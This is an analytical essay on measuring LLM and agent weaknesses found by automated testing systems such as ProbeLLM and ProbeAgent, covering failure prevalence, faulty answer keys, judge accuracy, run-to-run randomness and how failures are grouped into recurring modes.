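These methods can produce very different failure rates for the same model, and none of the rates measures the weakness's prevalence. Prevalence is how often the target fails across a defined set of tasks, such as everything a company's customers asked of it last month. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) states that "discovery is not prevalence". A verified failure shows that something can go wrong. The paper argues that estimating how often it goes wrong requires a defined population, a way of sampling from it, an account of how often users meet the relevant situation, and a denominator. The estimate must also allow for tests that depend on each other, as they do when each is a variation on the last.

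A found failure rate doesn't measure how often the target fails on users' questions, partly because the search favours tests that are likely to fail. Suppose that 1% of users' questions concern dates, and that the target fails 60% of those and 5% of all others. It then fails 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 5%, or about 5.6%, of all questions. A finder that notices the problem with dates and uses 80 of its 100 tests on them can expect 48 failures on dates and one elsewhere, so it would report a failure rate of 49%.

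The finder also draws its tests from an unknown distribution. Nobody can list the questions that ProbeLLM's generator might have written or say how likely each one was, and a different generator has different tendencies. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average failure rate of 31% on tests written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 56% on tests written by Llama 3.3 70B. On tests that started from the Python benchmark, the rates were 20% and 71%. Llama may have written harder questions or got more of the reference answers wrong. Similarly, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the success rate of attacks on chatbots estimates some quantity in a population of attacks, so researchers have to specify that population before they can draw a conclusion from the rate.

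*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a plain average over deliberately chosen tests is biased, but a weighted average can remove the bias when the probability of choosing each test is known. In the example about dates, each failure on dates should count as 0.01/0.80, or 0.0125, because the finder tested dates 80 times too often. Each failure on anything else should count as 0.99/0.20, or 4.95. The weighted total is 48 × 0.0125 + 1 × 4.95 = 5.55, and dividing by the 100 tests gives the correct failure rate, 5.55%.

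But nearly all of that estimate comes from the one failure outside dates. If there had by chance been two such failures, the estimate would have been 10.5%, and with none it would have been 0.6%. The correction is right on average but unreliable when the search has rarely tested the tasks that make up most of ordinary use. It doesn't work at all if some tasks the target would fail had no chance of being selected. ProbeLLM always takes the highest-scoring node and has no list of tasks to draw from, so its results can't be corrected this way. SEA has a list of 28.8 million paragraphs, but at each step the paragraphs it hasn't retrieved have no chance of being selected.

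Kim and colleagues designed a search that meets these conditions. They took nine templates for school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. The population is all versions of a template, each equally likely. Software draws a batch of versions, notes which names and numbers appear in the ones the target fails, and makes those more likely in the next batch. After ten rounds it estimates the failure rate as

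(1/M) Σ f(Zᵢ) P(Zᵢ)/Q(Zᵢ).

Here M is the number of versions tested, and f(Zᵢ) is 1 if the target failed version Zᵢ and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of that version in the population, and Q is its probability under the search. Kim and colleagues reserve between 10% and 50% of the draws for ordinary random sampling so that every version keeps some chance of selection.

The search needed up to 156 times fewer tests than random sampling to estimate the failure rate with equal precision, though in some cases it needed almost as many. The reduction was largest when failures were rare and concentrated on a few values, as with the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the majority of several answers to the same problem was wrong, which filters out occasional slips. On one template, the estimated failure rates were 0.0254% for GPT-oss-20b and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B,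 two models that would appear perfect on an ordinary benchmark. These are true prevalences, but for a narrow population in which every version of a problem about juggling balls is equally common, which doesn't match what users ask.

### What a random sample would add

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to draw tasks at random from a population that matters and count the failures. Suppose a company reruns 1,000 tasks drawn at random from its agent's records. The agent has to save a file in 120 of them and fails to in 18. It therefore fails in about 15% of the tasks that require saving a file, and in 1.8% of all tasks. A finder's report gives neither figure. The first shows how serious the weakness is when a file has to be saved, and the second shows how much of the company's work it affects.

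Random sampling is poor at discovering weaknesses. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about one in a million would take about 10 million random tests. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain no such failures. It makes sense to search first and then use a sample to measure what the search has found. If file tasks are rare, the company can also sample them more heavily and weight the results to correct for this. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) develops a method of this sort, which marks only a small part of a fixed pool of tasks while keeping the estimate unbiased for the whole pool.

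Some decisions can be made without knowing how common a failure is. Palia and colleagues note that a single verified failure can justify a repair if the harm is severe enough, such as when a model gives usable help with building a chemical weapon.

Where prevalence does matter, the best population to sample is usually real use. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* uses recent ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. The study covered about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Users who refuse are missing from the sample, so the estimates hold for them only if they use ChatGPT in similar ways. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compares the method with estimates from a set of deliberately challenging prompts. For kinds of misbehaviour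 whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the real rate in all four comparisons.

Few others can do this, because, as OpenAI points out, laboratories usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. A company that uses a model can still sample its own past tasks, but the resulting estimate applies only to that company's work.

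## Whether the test and its answer key are right

A failure rate is only as good as the records behind it, whether the tests come from a search or from a random sample of real tasks. A recorded failure is a false failure when the fault lies in the test or its marking and not in the target. False failures can arise in at least five ways:

- The question may be ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues list as a basic coding error one model's answer to a request for a Python function that "imports all functions" from the module `os` and returns the current folder. The model wrote `import os`, which makes every function in the module available. This is an error only if the request meant `from os import *`, and Python 3 doesn't allow that form inside a function.
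- The reference answer may be wrong. If the generator counts cancelled orders in a sales total, an agent that correctly leaves them out will fail.
- The judge may reject a correct response, for example by treating "one half" as different from 0.5.
- The environment may be broken. When Huang and colleagues compared agents on a fixed set of ProbeAgent's tasks, they had to exclude environments in which an agent's software couldn't start. Some of these blocked the network although the software needed it for installation.
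- The checker may enforce a requirement that the instructions leave out. Some of ProbeAgent's checkers compared files byte by byte, so an agent could fail over the spacing around a separator, which the instructions didn't specify.

### Why a search collects false failures

Suppose a finder runs 1,000 tests and 60 of them have a wrong reference answer. The target will fail nearly all of those 60, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. It may pass a few by making the same mistake as the generator, or because the judge misses the mismatch. If the target fails 95% of those 60 tests and 10% of the 940 valid ones, the finder reports 57 false failures and 94 genuine ones, so 38% of the 151 reported failures are false.

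A stronger model might fail only 2% of the valid tests, or about 19. The 57 false failures would remain, so about 75% of its reported failures would be false.

In general, let w be the share of tests with a wrong key, m the share of those that the target fails, and r the target's failure rate on valid tests. Then

false share of reported failures = wm / (wm + (1 − w)r).

The table gives this share when m is 95%.

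| Failure rate on valid tests | 1% wrong keys | 6% wrong keys | 13% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 11% | 22% |
| 10% | 9% | 38% | 59% |
| 2% | 32% | 75% | 88% |

Models move down the table as they improve, so a finder that was reliable enough for last year's model can be unreliable for this year's, even if its tests are just as good. A wrong answer key also does more harm when the target model is strong. A weak model will often get the question wrong anyway, so a failing grade is still correct. A strong model is more likely to have the right answer where the generator made a mistake, and the key then marks that answer as a failure.

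ProbeLLM's results suggest how large the effect is. Huang and colleagues ran it on successive OpenAI models, and the average failure rate it found fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2. Their auditors judged 6.4% of ProbeLLM's reference answers wrong. If that rate held in both searches and the models were marked wrong on 95% of the tests with wrong reference answers, about 8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's recorded failures and about 21% of GPT-5.2's were false. These figures are rough because the share of wrong reference answers may differ between searches.

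The calculation also assumes that faulty tests turn up at a constant rate, but a search can increase that rate. AutoDetect's Questioner is told to write questions that score below 3, and an unsolvable question easily meets that target. In ProbeLLM's Micro tree, a flaw in the original question may carry over to its variations. Suppose the model fails nine of ten tests written from a flawed question and five of ten written from a question that exposes a real weakness. The selection rule ranks the flawed question higher because both have the same number of visits and the flawed one has the higher failure rate.

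The seeds have a similar problem. ProbeLLM starts from benchmark questions that the target failed, so any wrong keys in the benchmark are over-represented among its seeds. ProbeAgent also starts from tasks the target failed, but first checks that the benchmark's own solution passes and that doing nothing fails.

It is unclear whether faulty tests accumulate during a search. AutoDetect's scores fell from round to round, which would happen if the questions got harder or if more of them were faulty. Cheng and colleagues report their audit only for the whole search, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

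### What the human audits measured

Several groups have asked people to check a finder's tests. The table gives the main results.

| System | Sample | Tests judged sound | Reference answers judged correct | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 150 tests, 50 per task | 98.0% reasonable | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| Automated Capability Discovery | Tasks that GPT-4o wrote for itself | 92.2% valid | – | F1 of 0.86 |
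| ProbeLLM | Tests from both search trees | 93.6% answerable, 96.4% unambiguous | 93.6% | 100% |
| ProbeAgent | 20 environments | 70% free of key and format faults | 95% | – |

None of these figures measures what share of reported failures are false. To measure that, the auditors would have had to sample only recorded failures, and it seems none did. AutoDetect's annotation sheet allows for items without a "wrong" label, and the survey for Automated Capability Discovery covered tasks the target passed as well as tasks it failed. Huang and colleagues say they drew ProbeLLM's sample from both trees and don't mention restricting it to failures. In ProbeAgent, they sampled environments regardless of the results.

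The choice of sample makes a large difference. In the example of 1,000 tests, an auditor who checked 150 tests at random would expect to find nine wrong keys, and could report that 94% of the keys were right. An auditor who checked the 151 reported failures would find 57 wrong keys. Checking even 50 of the reported failures would help. If 19 of them turned out to be false, the share of false failures in the whole list would probably be between 26% and 52%. That range is wide, but a developer would know not to start repairs from the unchecked list.

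AutoDetect's figures give rough limits. The 87.3% figure means about 19 of the 150 reference answers were wrong, but a wrong reference doesn't always lead to a failure. GPT-4 scores each response on a scale, and many instructions have several acceptable responses, so a good response can score well even when the reference is poor. The 88.7% figure is more useful because it concerns the final label, and it means the annotators disputed about 17 labels.

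The failure rates found for the ten models averaged about 43%, so a representative sample would contain about 65 recorded failures. Cheng and colleagues don't say how many of the 17 disputed labels were false failures and how many were false passes. The share of recorded failures that were false could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all 17 were false passes, to about a quarter, if all 17 were false failures. For Llama 3 70B, which had an average failure rate of 21.5%, the same rate of disputed labels could account for up to half of the recorded failures.

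The true agreement may also be lower than 88.7%. The annotators saw GPT-4's analysis of each response, and their instructions allowed them to use it. An annotator who reads the judge's reasoning first is more likely to accept its verdict. Even so, the three annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.44 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Lu and colleagues asked online participants to judge tasks from Automated Capability Discovery. Participants read each task's description, its exact instructions and GPT-4o's answer, then decided whether the task was valid and the answer correct. The F1 score of 0.86 combines the share of answers passed by the automatic scoring that people also accepted with the share of answers accepted by people that the scoring also passed. Both rates count answers that passed, so the F1 score can be high even when many of the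 recorded failures are false. Suppose people accept 70 of 100 answers, the scoring passes 74, and 62 answers are in both groups. The F1 score is 0.86, but people accept eight of the 26 answers the scoring failed, so 31% of the recorded failures would be false.

Lu and colleagues also found that the automatic scoring was slightly lenient. It passed answers that people rejected more often than it failed answers that people accepted. The scoring and the participants agreed least on tasks that the participants rated "Very Difficult". Lu and colleagues see this as a weakness of the automatic scoring, but the participants may also have made more mistakes on those tasks. A system that searches for a strong model's weaknesses will produce many such tasks, and checking them may require experts.

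ProbeLLM's auditors were four doctoral students and an undergraduate in computer science, and all five judged every item. They marked down 6.4% of items for answerability, 3.6% for ambiguity and 6.4% for a wrong reference answer. The total share of defective items was therefore between about 6.4%, if the faults overlapped as much as possible, and about 16.4%, if no item had more than one. The auditors also saw the evidence ProbeLLM had gathered for each answer, which makes checking faster but may lead an auditor to miss a mistake that the evidence also contains.

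ACE's mathematics problems had the lowest error rate, with one wrong solution in 159. With keys that accurate, if a target fails 2% of valid tests, about 23% of its recorded failures would be false, instead of 75%. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a model can check a solution by substitution or by a second method.

### How accurate the judges are

The 100% agreement for ProbeLLM's judge shows only that GPT-5.2 can tell whether two short answers match. The auditors compared the target's response with the reference answer, just as the judge did. If the reference was wrong and the target was right, both would record a mismatch and that would count as agreement, so the 100% figure doesn't reduce the 6.4% rate of wrong keys.

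Judging an agent is harder because the judge has to work out what the agent changed. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges on 516 recorded runs of 155 tasks, which covered web research, work with files and databases, and office programs. For most of the runs, the researchers used checking scripts and manual inspection to establish whether the run had succeeded.

Some judges could only read the record of the run. Their F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 53.5 for GPT-5.1 to 75.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Other judges could also use tools to search the web or inspect the files, databases and screens that the agent left behind. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 without tools to 72.4 with them, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3.

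These scores are worse than they look. If half the runs are successes, a judge that approves every run scores 66.7. For the file and database tasks, Shi and colleagues kept up to three successful and three failed runs per task, so the split was roughly even. GPT-5.1 scored 46.3 on the file tasks. With an even split, a judge scores that low only if it rejects at least about 40% of the successful runs. In a finder, each of those rejections would be a false failure.

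A judge that can open the folder is much less likely to report a missing file when the file is there. More reasoning helped less consistently. With tools, GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek V3.2 did no better when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek's scores did rise when it could take more steps in the environment. The judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Shi and colleagues had removed ambiguous tasks from several parts of the benchmark, and the tasks a judge sees inside a finder aren't filtered that way.

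Checking the result with an ordinary program, where possible, avoids some of these errors. Huang and colleagues surveyed 45,811 benchmark tasks for ProbeAgent and found that a program could compute the verdict for 88.1% of them. Tasks that needed a model as judge were mostly in benchmarks with simulated users, such as customer-service conversations. For ProbeAgent environments with a model as judge, they reran the reference solutions 225 times across 72 environments and saw no variation in the score. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that its scores are correct.

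### Checking answers with code and sources

A generator can reduce wrong answer keys by computing or looking up the answer instead of relying on what the model learned in training. ProbeLLM's generator used Python for most of its questions, and a more even mix of Python and web search for the answers. Python prevents arithmetic errors, and a web page can correct factual ones.

Neither running code nor searching the web protects against a misunderstanding of the question. If the generator's program includes cancelled orders when the question excludes them, the total will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. A web search can return an outdated page, or a page about a different person with the same name. ProbeLLM's generator had both tools, and 6.4% of its answer keys were still wrong.

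It is hard to tell how much the tools helped. Huang and colleagues credit them for ProbeLLM's questions scoring higher for quality than those of AutoDetect and PAIR in a human evaluation. But they used their own simplified version of AutoDetect, and the evaluation didn't include ProbeLLM without tools. They also found that tests written with tools exposed more failures than tests written by rewording. The tests written with tools may have been harder, or more of their answer keys may have been wrong. Auditing the keys separately for each tool would distinguish these explanations.

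A second model, ideally from a different company, could check the answer without seeing the first model's work. When several strong models agree on an answer that contradicts the key, a person should check the key before anyone counts their answers as failures.

### ProbeAgent's three checks

A test for an agent has more parts that can go wrong than a question does, because its instruction, files, checker and reference solution must all be consistent with one another. ProbeAgent accepts a test only if it passes three checks.

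The first check runs the test twice. In one run, the software carries out the reference solution, which must pass. In the other it does nothing, which must fail. If g is the checker, π* the reference solution and "nop" the run in which nothing happens, the condition is

g(π*) = 1 and g(nop) = 0.

For the unsaved report, the reference solution computes the total and saves the file. If the checker rejects this solution, it may be looking in the wrong folder. If the checker accepts the run in which nothing happened, the folder may already contain a copy of the report.

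The second check inspects the checker's source to make sure its conditions are visible and don't depend on something outside the test. In the third, a separate agent compares the instruction with the checker and the environment, looking for missing requirements, shortcuts and places where the solution is exposed. The builder has up to five rounds or 30 minutes to produce an acceptable version.

Over 1,451 rounds, the first check rejected 349 candidates. The review then rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102, or 58%. The second check recorded no rejections, but the reviewer noticed hidden conditions in 59 rounds. One task can go through several rounds, so these numbers count attempts, not distinct tasks.

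| What the reviewer found | Rounds |
|---|---|
| A shortcut earns a pass without the intended work | 565 |
| The checker doesn't test the requested outcome | 323 |
| The checker enforces an unstated requirement | 255 |
| The instruction omits a rule needed for the task | 220 |
| The instruction can't be followed as written | 92 |
| The task makes a claim that nothing in it implements | 81 |
| The reviewer can't see some of the checker's conditions | 59 |
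| The environment exposes the solution | 51 |

Running the reference solution can't catch most of these faults. If the task leaves out a requirement, the builder still knows about it and writes a reference solution that meets it. A run that does nothing can't reveal a shortcut because it doesn't try one. And if the builder has misunderstood the task, the checker and the reference solution can contain the same mistake, so the solution passes.

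Huang and colleagues describe a case in which the builder started from a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines and produced an unrelated code-editing task. That task could have passed the first check if its checker and solution matched each other, so the builder must now preserve the original question and outcome. In a later automatic comparison, 2.2% of 222 new versions still changed the expected answer.

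Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the reviewer's 638 rejections a person would agree with, so some of the rejected tests may have been sound. Rejecting a sound test is a less serious error for a finder than accepting a defective one, because it wastes some computation, while a defective test can lead a developer to pursue a weakness that doesn't exist.

Of the six faulty environments the hand audit found, one had a wrong expected value and five had an ambiguous output format. Because the sample was small, the share of environments with either fault could plausibly range from 15% to 52%, and the share with a wrong expected value from 1% to 24%.

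Huang and colleagues also sorted 940 recorded failures and called 95.0% of them substantive. They attributed 3.1% to the harness, the software that runs the agent, and 1.9% to formatting. This is the only figure from these systems specifically about recorded failures, and it seems to conflict with the hand audit. That may be partly because an agent can fail for a genuine reason even in a faulty environment. For example, an agent that never writes a file has failed even if the checker is too strict about spacing.

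But the sorting used only three categories: task completion, harness and formatting. A failure caused by a wrong expected value would probably be classed as task completion and count as substantive. So the 95.0% doesn't show that only one failure in 20 is false. To show that, someone would have to solve the failed tasks independently and compare the results with the checker's.

Huang and colleagues reran the reference solutions in nine environments where every tested agent had failed, and all nine passed. This shows that the checkers in those environments can be satisfied. The checkers may still enforce hidden requirements, because the builder that produced the reference solutions could read the checkers and meet those requirements.

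One of ProbeAgent's failure descriptions, supported by 11 failures, is that agents leave generated or modified files outside the permitted area. If the instructions tell the agent to leave nothing behind, these agents have a weakness in following instructions. If only the checker contains that rule, all 11 failures are false, and they would recur on any new task with the same hidden rule.

### False passes

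The two faults the reviewer found most often, shortcuts and checkers that ignore the requested outcome, mainly produce false passes. If the checker for the report looks only for a file with the right name, an agent that saves an empty file passes, and the finder has no record of the failure.

Existing benchmarks have this problem too. Huang and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, which attributed 31% of the passing repairs to weak tests and 33% to solutions that had leaked into the task. Automated Capability Discovery used lenient scoring, so some of the capabilities it lists may not be real because they rest on false passes.

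False passes are hard to notice in a finder's report because few people will read through the passed tests. Readers see the failed tests and may spot a wrong answer key among them. Random samples such as the one for AutoDetect include passes, so an audit can count false passes if it reports the two kinds of error separately.

A false pass can also misdirect the search. In ProbeLLM, each pass lowers the failure rate of the question the test came from, so the search becomes less likely to return to that question. If the checker wrongly passes the first two or three tests of a real weakness, the search may use the rest of its budget elsewhere. Fixing the checker later and re-marking the old responses would recover those failures, but not the ones that further tests might have found.

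## Whether separate failures form one recurring weakness

When the test and its marking are sound, a recorded failure shows only that the target got one task wrong on one occasion. It might pass the same task on a second try. Even if it fails every time, the cause may be specific to that task. A finder that reports a weakness has to rule out both possibilities.

### Failures that happen by chance

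Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can fail a task and pass it on the next run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often this happens by running several coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. An agent built on the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in an average run. It solved 76.2% at least once in five runs, but only 49.1% in all five. These figures imply that when the agent failed a task, it had about a 35% chance of solving it at least once in four more tries. Results still varied when the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, was set to zero.

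Agents that operate a computer through its screen vary even more. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a strong agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. For the roughly 42% of tasks that the agent completed in some runs but not all, whether a finder recorded a failure would depend on which run it saw.

Repeat runs can separate occasional failures from consistent ones, but three may be too few. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. *SaaS-Bench* treats the Doubao result as a sign of a deterministic failure. That may be right, but a model that did this badly in only 60% of runs would still do so three times in a row 22% of the time.

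Measures of consistency can also mislead a finder, which needs to know how often a failed run would be followed by another failure on the same question. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran models 64 times on each question and split the variation in results into differences between questions and differences between runs on the same question. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, differences between runs made up 70% of the variation for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-5. Even so, the published figures imply that GPT-4o's failures were more likely to recur, with a failed run followed by another failure about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5. GPT-4o answered correctly in only 6.6% of runs, so most of the unpredictability was in its rare successes.

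Two runs may also end in the same failure because of different errors. The agent may leave the report unsaved in one run because it stops early, and in another because it tries to write to a folder it can't access. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent reaches the same outcome separately from whether it takes similar steps.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question and noise from testing only a sample of the possible questions. Rerunning a task reduces only the first kind, so a finder also needs to test new tasks and state what they should have in common.

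### Asking a model to name the pattern

The simplest way to get such a statement is to show a language model a list of failures and ask what they share. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, did this with a method called Self-Challenge. They collected 189 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and had it summarise the errors into 14 patterns. GPT-4 then wrote 40 new questions for each pattern, ten in each of four subject areas. People checked its answers and commented on whether each question had caused an error, and GPT-4 used the comments to rewrite the pattern. After two rounds, eight patterns remained, because the researchers had dropped those for which more than half of the new questions consistently failed to cause an error.

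Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4 write a larger set of questions from the eight patterns, on 30 randomly chosen subjects. They removed questions that were open-ended or no longer fit their pattern, which left 1,835. GPT-4 answered 45% of these correctly. It got 9% right on manipulating text, such as rearranging letters, but 68% right on complex logic and paradoxes.

On four of the eight patterns, GPT-4 answered more than half of the new questions correctly, so those four would have failed the standard that Chen and colleagues used to keep them. The new subjects and the filtering may explain part of the drop in errors. Another likely reason is that the researchers revised and selected the patterns using the earlier questions, so some survived because they fitted those questions well. The larger set is the fairer test because the researchers did not use it to choose the patterns.

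The revised patterns also contain instructions for writing hard questions. One originally said only that GPT-4 struggles with complex sentences, but the final version adds examples and an instruction to use long sentences with several clauses. This makes failures easier to produce but harder to interpret, because a model can fail a very hard question for many reasons. The other models that Chen and colleagues tested did worse than GPT-4 overall, which they take as evidence that the error patterns are universal, but it could also mean that the questions are hard. Their case is strongest for text manipulation, where no model got more than 12% right. A plausible cause is that language models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so their input doesn't directly show the spelling.

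### ProbeLLM's clusters

ProbeLLM uses software to group the failures before a model describes the groups. After the search, GPT-5.2 writes a short account of how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer. The software joins this account to the question and embeds the combined text. Huang and colleagues include the account because embedding the questions alone would mostly group failures by topic.

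HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then groups failures where many embeddings lie close together and leaves the rest unassigned. To describe a large cluster, a language model receives a few failures from its centre, which should show the typical error. It also receives several from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. These pairs should show where the error stops.

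Many failures don't fit into any cluster, so they don't support any reported failure mode. The unassigned share was 37.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and across the five targets with published figures it ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leaving failures unassigned can be correct, because some really are isolated and forcing them into groups would invent weaknesses.

Huang and colleagues compare the 37.0% with 60.9% for their version of AutoDetect and 77.2% for PAIR on the same target, and conclude that ProbeLLM's discoveries are cleaner. The search method itself could produce much of this difference. ProbeLLM's Micro tree generates variations on earlier questions, and these have similar embeddings whether or not they expose the same error. Twenty versions of one question are therefore likely to form a dense region.

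The clusters also depend on the program's settings. Huang and colleagues repeated the clustering with various minimum cluster sizes and density requirements. For each pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, they measured how often the pair stayed together under the others. The average ranged from 55% to 82% across four targets. They call this consistently high, but an average of 55% means that these pairs were separated nearly half the time. All of the runs used the same failures and embeddings, so they don't test whether a second search would lead to the same clusters.

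Human judges found the clusters coherent. They gave the written descriptions average scores of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the intruder 93.3% of the time. This test is weaker than it looks, because a judge can often find the intruder by noticing the topic. A chemistry question stands out among four database questions even if all five answers contain different errors.

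One published failure mode, about designing a library database, groups two different errors. According to the description, the target stores each author's name in the table of books as well as in a separate table of authors, and it also writes validity rules that most database systems would reject. Fixing one error wouldn't fix the other. They seem to share a cluster because both turn up when someone asks for a database design.

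### Why one more failure is weak confirmation

Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem that ProbeLLM can confirm a failure mode from a single failure. They assume that every question sufficiently similar to the failed one has at least some probability p of failing too. If the search writes n independent variations, the probability that at least one of them fails is at least

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which approaches 1 as n grows. The mathematics is correct, but the proof treats one additional failure as confirmation of the mode, and one failure is very little evidence. If a target fails 10% of all questions of this difficulty, whatever they are about, ten variations will supply another failure 65% of the time. Twenty will do so 88% of the time. With enough variations, almost any failure would be "confirmed" on a model that makes occasional mistakes.

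The theorem also doesn't match the paper's definition, which requires the average failure rate in the region to exceed a threshold. One failure in ten variations suggests a rate near 10%. Showing that the region is unusual would require comparing this rate with the target's failure rate on similar questions outside the region.

### How ProbeAgent tests for recurrence

ProbeAgent asks for more than one further failure. It starts with an explanation of a failed run, which a language model writes after reading the task, the checker's output and the record of what the agent did. The explanation has four parts:

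- the wrong action, or the action the agent left out
- the point in the task where this happened
- the trigger, meaning the condition in the task that led to the error
- the action that would have corrected it.

With the unsaved report, the agent finished the computation but did not save the file. The requirement to deliver a file triggered the failure, and the correction is to write the file before stopping.

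The builder then writes sibling tasks, which keep the trigger but change the subject, the data, the tools or the output format. Siblings must pass the same checks as other ProbeAgent tests. The same agent attempts each one, normally three times, and a language model decides whether each run repeats the original error.

ProbeAgent applies the two-thirds standard to siblings instead of runs, and counts a sibling as a recurrence if the error appears in any of its runs. It classes an error that meets the standard as agent behaviour. If at least three siblings produce no recurrence, it classes the error as specific to the original task. It labels results in between "weak" and leaves explanations with fewer than three siblings unverified.

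The experiment covered 22 configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it as an agent. ProbeAgent collected 1,244 explained failures from 347 environments. The recurrence analysis covers 239 proposed explanations. The search ran out of budget before testing 120 of them, and the results for the other 119 are below.

| Result of sibling testing | Explanations | Share of the 119 |
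|---|---|---|
| The error recurred in no sibling | 48 | 40.3% |
| It recurred in fewer than two-thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
| It recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

In the work on ProbeAgent, about half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings never recurred, and about a fifth met the standard. All the explanations came from failures on validated tests, and a language model had found a cause for each in the record, but most didn't describe something the agent regularly did elsewhere. A finder that stops at a plausible explanation will therefore probably report many weaknesses that don't recur.

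### From failures to 536 descriptions

ProbeAgent groups failures by cause in a separate step. It embeds each explanation and links pairs that are very similar, using a language model to decide many of the borderline pairs. These links can chain together failures that have little in common, because the first may resemble the second and the second the third without the first resembling the third. To prevent this, ProbeAgent keeps a group together only if its members are more similar to one another, on average, than any member is to any outsider.

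Huang and colleagues sorted 961 failures into 505 groups with the rule and 23 without it, and one of those 23 held 650 failures. So the number of failure modes a finder reports depends heavily on how strictly it groups failures, and a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a weaker agent.

A language model then writes a description of each group that must not fit the 15 most similar failures outside the group. The 1,244 failures formed 565 groups, and 536 of these groups got an acceptable description. One description is of an agent that transfers a customer to a human and then omits the required closing steps. Another is of an agent that keeps planning a necessary action but never takes it.

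Most of these descriptions cover a failure that ProbeAgent found only once, since 361 of the 565 groups contain a single failure. No sibling test is linked to 404 of the groups, and only 33 are linked to one that met the standard for agent behaviour. That number may still be too high, because a group can inherit a sibling test's result when its failure came from the same environment as the tested failure, even if the two involve different errors. The 536 descriptions are better understood as hypotheses, about 6% of which have some support from new tasks.

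In one of two checks on the descriptions, Huang and colleagues withheld every fourth failure before grouping the rest. A language model read the descriptions and assigned each withheld failure to one of them, or to none. The model then compared each assigned failure with the first member of its group, and judged that the two shared an error 88.5% of the time. This figure leaves out failures that matched no description, so it can't show how much of the target's behaviour the descriptions cover. The same model made both judgments, and the withheld failures could come from tasks that had already contributed to the descriptions, because the researchers withheld individual failures instead of whole tasks.

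In the second check, two human annotators each read 30 withheld failures, once with the assigned description and once with a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. On average they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. With only 30 failures, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. This is good evidence that the descriptions describe particular failures accurately and fairly specifically. It doesn't show whether a weakness recurs, because a description can fit one failure and no others.

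A repeated error can also come from the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time in 46% of its runs under one agent program, Terminus 2, and in 12% to 13% under three others. An agent that runs out of time may well leave a report unsaved, and could do so on every sibling. Huang and colleagues compared these four setups in pairs and found three cases where a pair shared a group of failures. When they counted only completed runs, one case remained. Running out of time is a real problem for a customer who uses Terminus 2, but the remedy might be a longer time limit instead of a better model.

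### What the two-thirds rule lets through

ProbeAgent's standard sounds strict, but counting an error if it appears in any of three runs makes it much easier to meet. Consider an agent that stops before delivering its result in 30% of runs, whatever the task requires. The chance that this happens at least once in three runs of a sibling is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance that it happens in at least two siblings out of three is then

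3 × 0.66² × 0.34 + 0.66³ ≈ 0.73.

So the error passes about 73% of the time, even though the supposed trigger has no effect on it. The table shows the chance of passing for other error rates, assuming three siblings and independent runs.

| Share of all runs with the error | One run per sibling | Three runs per sibling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 18% |
| 30% | 22% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 96% |

More runs normally make a test more reliable, but under this rule they make a false result more likely. ProbeAgent could avoid this by counting the share of runs that contain the error, or by requiring the error to appear in most of a sibling's runs.

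ProbeAgent can also miss a weakness that does recur. If the trigger causes an error in 10% of runs, there is a 39% chance that the error won't appear in any of the nine runs, and ProbeAgent would then class it as specific to the original task. Some of the 48 explanations that never recurred may therefore describe real but infrequent weaknesses. A 10% rate is still far too high for a serious error, such as deleting a customer's files.

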